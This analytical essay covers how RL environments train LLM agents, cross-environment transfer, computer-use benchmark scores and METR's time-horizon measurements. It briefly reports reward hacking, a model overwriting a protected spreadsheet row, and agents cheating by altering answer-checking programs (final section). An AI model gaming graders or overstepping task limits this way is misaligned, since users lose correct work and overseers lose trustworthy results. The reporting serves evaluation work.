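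DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If it costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. If the hotel costs between 500 and 800 yuan, only one restaurant needs a rating of at least 4.0, and the ticket must cost less than 180 yuan. The rules for cheaper hotels are looser still.

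The agent has 15 tools. Fourteen look up information, such as the hotels in a city or the transport between two cities, and the last submits the finished plan. A run might start with a list of cities and their hotels. After choosing a hotel at 820 yuan, the agent might find that the two restaurants it wants cost 380 yuan together. It then has to replace a restaurant or switch to a cheaper hotel, and switching hotels changes the rules for the rest of that day. Once the agent submits its plan, a program checks every condition, which is easy even when finding a valid plan takes a long search.

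An AI agent built this environment. It collected data from the internet, wrote the tools, and invented a simple task with a solution and a checker. The solution could use only the tools, which proved that the task was possible. The agent then made the task harder in stages, updating the solution and the checker each time. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

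The trip planner cannot damage anything, because its tools only read the data. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment where an agent's mistakes can change the data. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments. CoreCraft simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. An agent can process a return or update a support ticket, and later searches show the changed records. A language model grades the agent's final response against criteria that experts wrote for the task, such as pointing out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria that the response meets.

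### Moving small agents between environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in four others. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, SearchQA a set of questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld a simulated household, and BabyAI a simple grid world. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores out of 100:

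| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others, where the smaller model gained 3.3. Fifteen of the larger model's 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, but most of the total gain came from BabyAI, where its starting score was highest. Without the BabyAI tests, the average gain is 1.7 points.

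Training with a search engine gave the largest benefit in other environments, raising the WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into the search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Training in other environments improved ALFWorld scores little. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent that uses the wrong wording gets no hint about how to correct it.

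Training in BabyAI did the most harm, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list. But the same training nearly doubled the smaller model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4, so that dependence can't be the whole explanation.

Training transferred much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

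Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training an agent in one environment mostly lowered its success in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in one of WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld. In the comparison that covers all four, RL raised the success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 points. Success rates in the other three environments fell in all 12 cases, by an average of 4.4 points.

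The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first gave it some practice, which in one version was a short period of RL in WebShop. Later training in other environments cut that version's new WebShop skill by more than half. But it also lost ability it had not just acquired, as its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after more training in WebShop. The model family may matter too, since Cheng and colleagues had noted that Qwen models improve readily under RL.

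A second version started with supervised fine-tuning on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, which protected the skills those examples covered. After RL in Sokoban, its WebShop success rate fell by 11% of the starting value, compared with 56% for the version without the examples. Its skill at Sokoban, which the examples left out, became more vulnerable.

Developers can also avoid forgetting by training in each environment they care about. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mix of them. Direct training on many kinds of work is therefore practical, but it does not make the agent good at kinds of work left out of training.

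### Large models and simulated workplaces

Larger models with more realistic training have shown clearer gains. DeepSeek applied RL to a supervised fine-tuned version of its V3.2 model, using only synthetic tasks and with long reasoning switched off. The company reports substantial improvements on three benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test work with software tools. An earlier version, V3.2-Exp, had been trained as an agent only in code and search environments, which did not improve its results on these benchmarks.

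The result suggests that even extensive programming practice may not teach an agent to use other tools. But the two models had separate training runs, so they could differ in more than their environments. The synthetic tasks also resembled the tests more closely than the programming tasks did. Each gave the model a set of purpose-built functions and a request to fulfil, which is roughly what the three benchmarks do. DeepSeek says that the RL training did not include the benchmarks' own environments and tools, so the model had no direct practice on them, but it was still being tested on tasks fairly similar to those it had trained on.

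Surge AI used only one environment. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, once through 1,000 CoreCraft tasks. Its pass rate on 150 unseen CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on benchmarks outside CoreCraft:

| Benchmark | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple (one function call) | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel (several calls at once) | 91.0 | 95.5 |
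| τ²-bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in many applications) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail benchmark is close to the training, since both involve looking up orders and applying a shop's policies. Toolathlon is a better test of transfer because its 108 tasks cover 32 applications and include managing computer clusters and marking coursework. The gain of 6.8 points was well above the variation between the three test runs.

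This is good evidence that practice in one simulated office can help in others, though it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result and from one training run of one model. Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they did not train the model in a cruder one for comparison. They also suggest that gains were broadest on tasks with a structure like CoreCraft's, but their breakdown by task type gives scores only for the trained model, so it can't show where the gains were.

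Liu and colleagues found no advantage to training agents in more realistic environments. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than training in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They suggest that training transfers better when the environment gives the agent more information to sort through and requires longer plans. They call this evidence indicative because they compared only four environments.

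### Tool format, habits and task skill

An agent can do better on an unfamiliar benchmark because it calls tools correctly, has better working habits, or is better at the task itself. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a way to distinguish correct tool calling from greater skill at the task. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters only on mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter as a tool. They rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls separately.

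The trained models then used the same interpreter to answer questions in other subjects. On WebInstruct, which includes physics, biology, business and philosophy, the smaller model scored 73.6%, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model without the tool. At the larger size, the scores were 82.3% and 68.5%. Gains were smaller on the science questions of GPQA, with scores of 35.6% against 32.4% at the smaller size and 46.4% against 38.6% at the larger.

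Giving an ordinary model the interpreter without this training lowered its scores. The smaller model's score fell from 60.4% to 52.3% on WebInstruct and from 51.9% to 18.0% on MATH-500.

Removing the two-part reward, which presumably left only the reward for correct answers, had very different effects on mathematics and other subjects:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary model, no tool | Trained without two-part reward | Full training |
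|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 3.2 | 37.5 | 50.5 |
| 7B, WebInstruct (many subjects) | 60.4 | 60.2 | 73.6 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 4.2 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| 32B, WebInstruct (many subjects) | 68.5 | 68.9 | 82.3 |

Without that reward, the models became much better at mathematics but no better than an ordinary model in other subjects. Removing the standard way of submitting answers or the fixed prompt template also eliminated most of the WebInstruct gain. Transfer to other subjects therefore seems to have depended heavily on using the tool reliably.

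The experiment didn't include a model trained on mathematics without a tool, so it can't show how much ordinary reasoning practice contributed. The paper's text is inconsistent with its tables in places. For example, it gives the benefit of the two-part reward on WebInstruct as 10.2 points, but the table implies 13.4. The tests were sets of questions, and the interpreter was the same throughout, so the results show that a model can usefully apply a familiar tool to new subjects, which is easier than learning to work in a new environment.

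Working habits can carry over as well. After CoreCraft training, GLM 4.6 took an average of 33 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 28, and Mehta and colleagues think it was checking and refining its work more. The number of tasks it solved in all three test runs rose from 10 to 19, while the number it solved at least once rose only from 32 to 38. Much of the improvement was greater reliability on tasks it could already sometimes do, which matters a lot to users but is weaker evidence of new skill than solving new tasks would be.

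Too much checking can hurt performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledges that the finished model often verifies its work repeatedly, and that some runs exceed its 128,000-token limit, which lowers its scores on MCP-Mark. Training can also make runs shorter, as when Xi and colleagues' smaller model learned to finish BabyAI tasks in about four turns instead of eleven.

Skill at a particular kind of task seems harder to transfer. In one example from SearchQA, an agent trained in that environment made its searches more specific until it found the answer, while an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search. Xi and colleagues also used a language model to classify failed runs. In WebShop, losing track of earlier information accounted for 4% of failures among agents trained in WebShop and 22% among agents trained elsewhere.

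Liu and colleagues found that letting the model write out its reasoning step by step during RL helped it keep its abilities in other environments, though it did not always improve results in the training environment.

### Variety against quantity

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to add environments and not just tasks. If V(E) is an agent's expected performance in environment E, then training on more and more tasks in a single environment E₀ aims to maximise V(E₀). A general agent needs a high value of

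J = average of V(E) over the environments E that it may encounter

An agent can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, but the argument doesn't establish how much the two differ in practice. CoreCraft's results show that scores on both can rise together, at least when the other environments have something in common with the training environment.

The most direct test comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes training robots either on one object in several scenes or on several objects with one scene each. Adding scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. Success with unseen objects fell below its starting level, and only one of the two methods recovered as more scenes were added. When both kinds of training used eight tasks, varying the scenes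 gave 6.6 points more success in unseen scenes, and varying the objects gave 9.4 points more with unseen objects. Variety helped most when training varied the same thing that was new in the test. This seems likely to hold for software agents too, though robots face different problems.

The evidence for language-model agents is less direct. DeepSeek's full training collection has about 75,000 code and search tasks and only 4,417 synthetic ones, but the synthetic tasks were the ones that helped on the tool benchmarks. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, but the synthetic tasks also resembled the tests more closely, so the improvement could be due to variety, similarity or both. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports strong results on three benchmarks after training only in 1,000 synthetic environments, but this doesn't show that training in 100 would have produced worse results.

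Adding a second training environment had mixed effects in Xi and colleagues' experiments. Agents trained in WebShop and then another environment gained 10 to 16 points in TextCraft, apparently more than the 7 points gained from WebShop alone. But an agent trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone. Order also mattered, as training in BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order.

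Liu and colleagues added variety without building new environments. In half of the training runs, they inserted irrelevant details into what the agent read, such as a monitor in the household that showed a shopping page. For the version with supervised fine-tuning, this raised success rates in other environments by an average of 2.3 points, but eight of the nine rates were still below their starting levels.

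The number of environments is also a poor measure of variety. CoreCraft is one environment with 1,000 training tasks, while DeepSeek's synthetic environments average 2.4 tasks each. Barber and Denain note that in programming, developers often count each prepared copy of a code repository as a separate environment, even though the agent may use the same tools in all of them.

A better measure would compare the tools, information and goals in training with those in the test. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, even for open-weight models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other leading open models train agents with RL mainly on synthetic data, which they do not release.

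## Computer use, an ability developers train for directly

Computer use means operating ordinary programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Reasoning models were still bad at it after they had become very good at mathematics and code. Developers then bought and built training for it, and scores rose quickly. Some of those purchases became public, so outsiders can compare the rise in scores with a rough record of the training.

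### Why skill at mathematics and code was not enough

The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task has an instruction, a saved virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards. The agent sees screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolling and typing. A typical task takes a person about two minutes.

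A mathematics problem is given as text and doesn't change while the model works on it. A computer-use agent has to work out from an image where to click, and it can choose the right button but narrowly miss it, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes of an earlier smartphone agent. The screen can also change while the agent is thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on a harder successor to OSWorld, describes a booking task with a moving pop-up, where the agent clicks where the close button was a moment earlier. Solving equations gives a model no practice at locating buttons or keeping up with a changing screen, and writing code gives it very little.

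Some strong reasoning models did badly at computer use. On OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that lets agents call software tools as well as use the screen, OpenAI's o3 completed 25.2% of tasks within 50 steps, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3%. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a list of scores from many sources, gives 8.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, against 46.1% and 52.3% for two 8-billion-parameter models built for computer use. Yet GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that experts judged its work at least as good as a human expert's about 71% of the time.

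The 8.6% is probably too low. It seems to come from a research team's own test, and a model can fail simply because the test expects commands in a form it hasn't learned. But if computer use came free with reasoning, such small models should not have been able to compete at all. One founder of an environment company also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. (The founder's company may of course sell the alternatives.)

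Programming does help in one way, because an agent that can write code can often avoid working through the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to programs. This was efficient but brittle. In a purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

### What developers buy

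A training environment for computer use is often a copy of a website or business program. In Barber and Denain's example of a copy of Airbnb, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer. In a copy of Excel, the agent might build a pivot table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a reference solution. Live websites are less suitable because they change their layout, often block automated visitors, and can't be reset to the same starting state for thousands of attempts.

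According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 new companies were selling environments by January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Larger firms that used to sell human-labelled data, including Surge and Mercor, now sell environments too, and AI developers build some of their own. Google already owns much of the software that others have to copy, such as Docs, Sheets and Drive.

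A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Closer copies cost more, and one person Barber and Denain interviewed put a good copy of the workplace chat program Slack at around $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and one copied program can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks can easily cost more than the program. Buyers who want exclusive rights pay four to five times as much.

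The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest sum reported. That figure covers every kind of environment, including those for coding, and Anthropic may not have spent it. Neither Barber and Denain nor Kourabi and Patel give a total for what developers spent in 2026. Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computing, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

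Developers use the environments mostly for RL. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers also keep successful runs as examples for supervised training. They buy each copied site once and reuse it for later models. A site that OpenAI bought in 2025 may therefore have helped train a model it released in 2026, which makes it hard to match purchases with particular jumps in the scores.

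More copies do not guarantee better training. A researcher at one AI lab complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy, hastily generated websites on offer. Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks from screenshots alone (LLM Stats, *OSWorld Screenshot-only*) and 22.0% when allowed more steps (LLM Stats, *OSWorld Extended*). XLANG Lab then repaired the benchmark (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025), so later scores are not exactly comparable with these. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% on the new version in November 2025. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, above the 72.4% that people scored on the original tasks.

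Progress then slowed because the best models had little room left to improve. A June 2026 table by R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 85.4% and its successor, Mythos 5, at 85.0%, although Mythos 5 scored higher on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro (80.3% against 77.8%). In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system built around a model at 90.2%.

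XLANG Lab and its collaborators had meanwhile released OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the earlier version. In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges, and recovers the employee's details from an old report. Midway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Another detail is inconsistent, and the agent has to ask the user about it.

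Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld, but in June 2026 it completed 20.6% of the new tasks in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which looks like a very large jump.

Most of that apparent jump comes from a change of measure. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has an average of 27 checkpoints, and a task's score s runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the credit the agent earns. For N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two measures as follows:

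Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

Partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) / N

An agent that scores 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on five tasks has a full completion rate of 20% and a partial score of 72%. The 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 is a full completion rate, while the 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%.

Even 54.8% and 72.6% are not strictly comparable. OpenAI used only the 82 tasks that work without internet access, and it took them from an August release that, as Steel.dev warns, changed both tasks and grading. These are some of the published results:

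| Model | Full completion, % | Partial score, % | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | June release, all 108 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, another entry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | August release, tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |
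| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6 | August release, 82 offline tasks |

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting that differ by 13 points in full completion. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, does not explain the difference, though the entries may use different releases. OpenAI's table gives the same model a partial score of 70.2% on the offline tasks, and an earlier Anthropic table, which Vellum reproduces, gives it 75.4%. Astra's lead of 2.4 points over Claude Opus 5 therefore means little. Steel.dev's list from late November 2026 includes two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 70.5% and 69.2% on the offline tasks.

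Full completion is the more useful measure for anyone who wants to hand over a job, since an expenses claim with the wrong amount still needs redoing. Epoch AI uses this measure for its chart. By this measure, the best models completed about a fifth of the tasks in June and between a third and just under half by the autumn.

Published scores also differ on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in real software. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 34.2%. The higher figure may again include partial credit.

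### Whether the training explains the rise

The timing is consistent with direct training having improved computer use. Anthropic released its first model for computer use in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025 and ChatGPT Agent in July. Anthropic was discussing its billion-dollar budget by September, and Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that computer use had been high on its list of priorities for some time. Over roughly the same period, the share of OSWorld tasks that the best of these models completed rose from 22% to 66%. But models also improved at many other things in those months, so the timing alone is weak evidence that direct training caused the gains.

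Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's models, if Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o. In that case, better pre-training could not explain the progress from one to the next. RL on mathematics and code might explain it, but o3 had received a great deal of that training and still did poorly on OSWorld-MCP. Direct training on computer use is therefore the most likely cause of much of the later improvement, although OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

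If developers' choices of what to train drive progress, abilities should improve unevenly. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check of this. The last column below shows the gain as a share of the points GPT-5.6 Sol missed, which makes gains from high and low starting scores easier to compare.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, % | GPT-6 Astra, % | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
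| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9 | 92.7 | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4 | 64.6 | 54% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 65.7 | 72.6 | 20% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 | 7% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 | 4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 | 1% |

Astra gained much more on the two screen-based tests than on the three in biology and chemistry. This is roughly the pattern direct training would produce, and OpenAI attributes its progress in professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". But scientific computing improved more than OSWorld 2.0 did, and OpenAI does not disclose how much it trained for any of these fields. The biology tests may also be harder to improve on. The uneven gains are evidence against a single general improvement that raises every score equally,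 but they don't establish which abilities OpenAI trained for.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists computer use among Claude Opus 5's gains over Claude Opus 4.8. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is less impressive at hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If so, the model's progress depended on what Anthropic chose to train, though the evidence is weak because it rests on a blogger's reading of a company's document.

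Practice with screens does not obviously explain several things, including Astra's better vision. Its score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84 (out of 1), and whatever caused that may also have helped it find buttons on a screen. OpenAI might have trained it on sheet music, but a general improvement in vision is at least as plausible.

Programming skill also affects computer-use scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 runs, for example by pulling information directly out of the browser. A model that got better at programming would therefore score higher even if it got no better at using a mouse.

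The cause of the improvement on long tasks is the hardest to identify. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to lost instructions, missed messages and unchecked results, and says the agents had little trouble with basic clicking. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Newer models must have become better at some of this. They could have learned it in simulated offices or from long programming jobs, which also require an agent to remember instructions and check its work. The published scores can't show how much each contributed.

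### Programs that nobody copied

OSWorld is a poor test of how well models use unfamiliar software. It uses well-known programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP, and its tasks have been public since 2024, so developers could have trained their models on very similar ones.

The first results on OSWorld 2.0 are more informative because developers could not have copied its exact websites before the release. XLANG Lab built 31 sites for the benchmark, including an expenses portal and a travel site. The best models could operate the controls and earned about half of the available credit, so basic skill at using an interface evidently carries over to new ones. How far it carries over is less clear, because many of the sites imitate the kinds of email, banking and chat services that developers do copy. Later scores are weaker evidence because XLANG Lab released the sites with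 the benchmark.

The agents had more trouble with specialist programs. In FreeCAD, a program for engineering design, they read the dimensions from a drawing and built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. In a video-editing task, they lost the structure of the timeline. They could operate the programs but didn't know the work well enough, and practice on a copied shopping site would not have taught them engineering design or video editing.

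How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for these agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). Many of the hard tasks required quick reactions or a careful look at an image. METR had also found computer use far behind software when it compared domains.

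Demand for training environments offers a further clue about transfer. The blogger andersonbcdefg argued that if RL generalised at all, copies of more websites would soon lose their value, and vendors would have to build something as demanding as a heart-surgery simulator. Demand has moved partly in that direction. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth in environments for long business workflows across several programs, as one would expect if skill at clicking transfers well but knowledge of particular kinds of work does not. However, many of the interviewees sell such environments, and developers might want the new ones only because customers pay for that work.

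A direct test would give one agent equally difficult tasks in programs its developer had copied and in programs the developer had not copied. The test requires the list of copied programs, which developers keep confidential.

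## Software autonomy as METR has measured it

Developers have also trained agents heavily for software work, and METR's time horizons are the best-known record of their progress. In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The evidence for this growth is much stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

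### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR built its test from three collections of tasks. SWAA contains very short software tasks, HCAST contains longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning.

Most of the human times come from contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have not seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

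A task counts as long only if it is a single piece of work that people can't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. The process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because staff check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens.

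A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly affects how hard these tasks are.

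### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version of the suite, called Time Horizon 1.1 or TH1.1. It grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

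| Model | Old suite, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Confidence interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

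On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed. In the 32 months from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite, doubling every 5.6 months, and 91-fold on the new one, doubling every 5.0 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

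The starting date makes a larger difference. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards (interval 107 to 161 days), which is about sevenfold growth per year. From 2024 onwards, it doubled every 89 days, or about 17-fold per year. Over the full record since 2019, for which METR used the old suite's results for the oldest models, it doubled every 196 days, or about 3.6-fold per year. The rate from 2024 covers the shortest period, so a few models can change it a lot.

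In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the statistical fit that discourages extreme estimates. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January table therefore slightly overstates the newest models' horizons and the rate of growth. But even a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates.

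Uncertainty about the newest models was a bigger problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to determine the limit of its ability. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be real or a statistical artefact.

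### The ceiling and the second suite

METR (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its February progress report. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The model's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the suite's range. Requiring a higher success rate is one way to keep using an old test, but estimating a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the estimate.

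METR needed longer tasks, but measuring how long people take on them requires a lot of skilled work. If three people each take a week to finish a task, one data point requires three weeks of work, plus the time of anyone who gives up. Even in TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a second suite, TH2. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year.

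TH2's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days that METR found with TH1.1. So TH2 gives no sign that growth stopped when models reached the end of the old suite. It also doesn't show that growth sped up further, because the two suites contain different tasks and the rate depends on the period it covers.

Errors in the estimated task lengths would affect the latest horizons much more than the long-run rate of growth. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 9.4 doublings in about 42 months, or one every 4.4 months. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true lengths, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours, but the average doubling time would rise only to 5.0 months. The same error would matter more over a shorter period, lengthening the doubling time since o3, released in April 2025, from 3.9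 to 5.0 months.

### How cheating changes a result

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs in which a model cheated, for example by finding the expected answer or changing the program that checks answers. Several reviewers then examine each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

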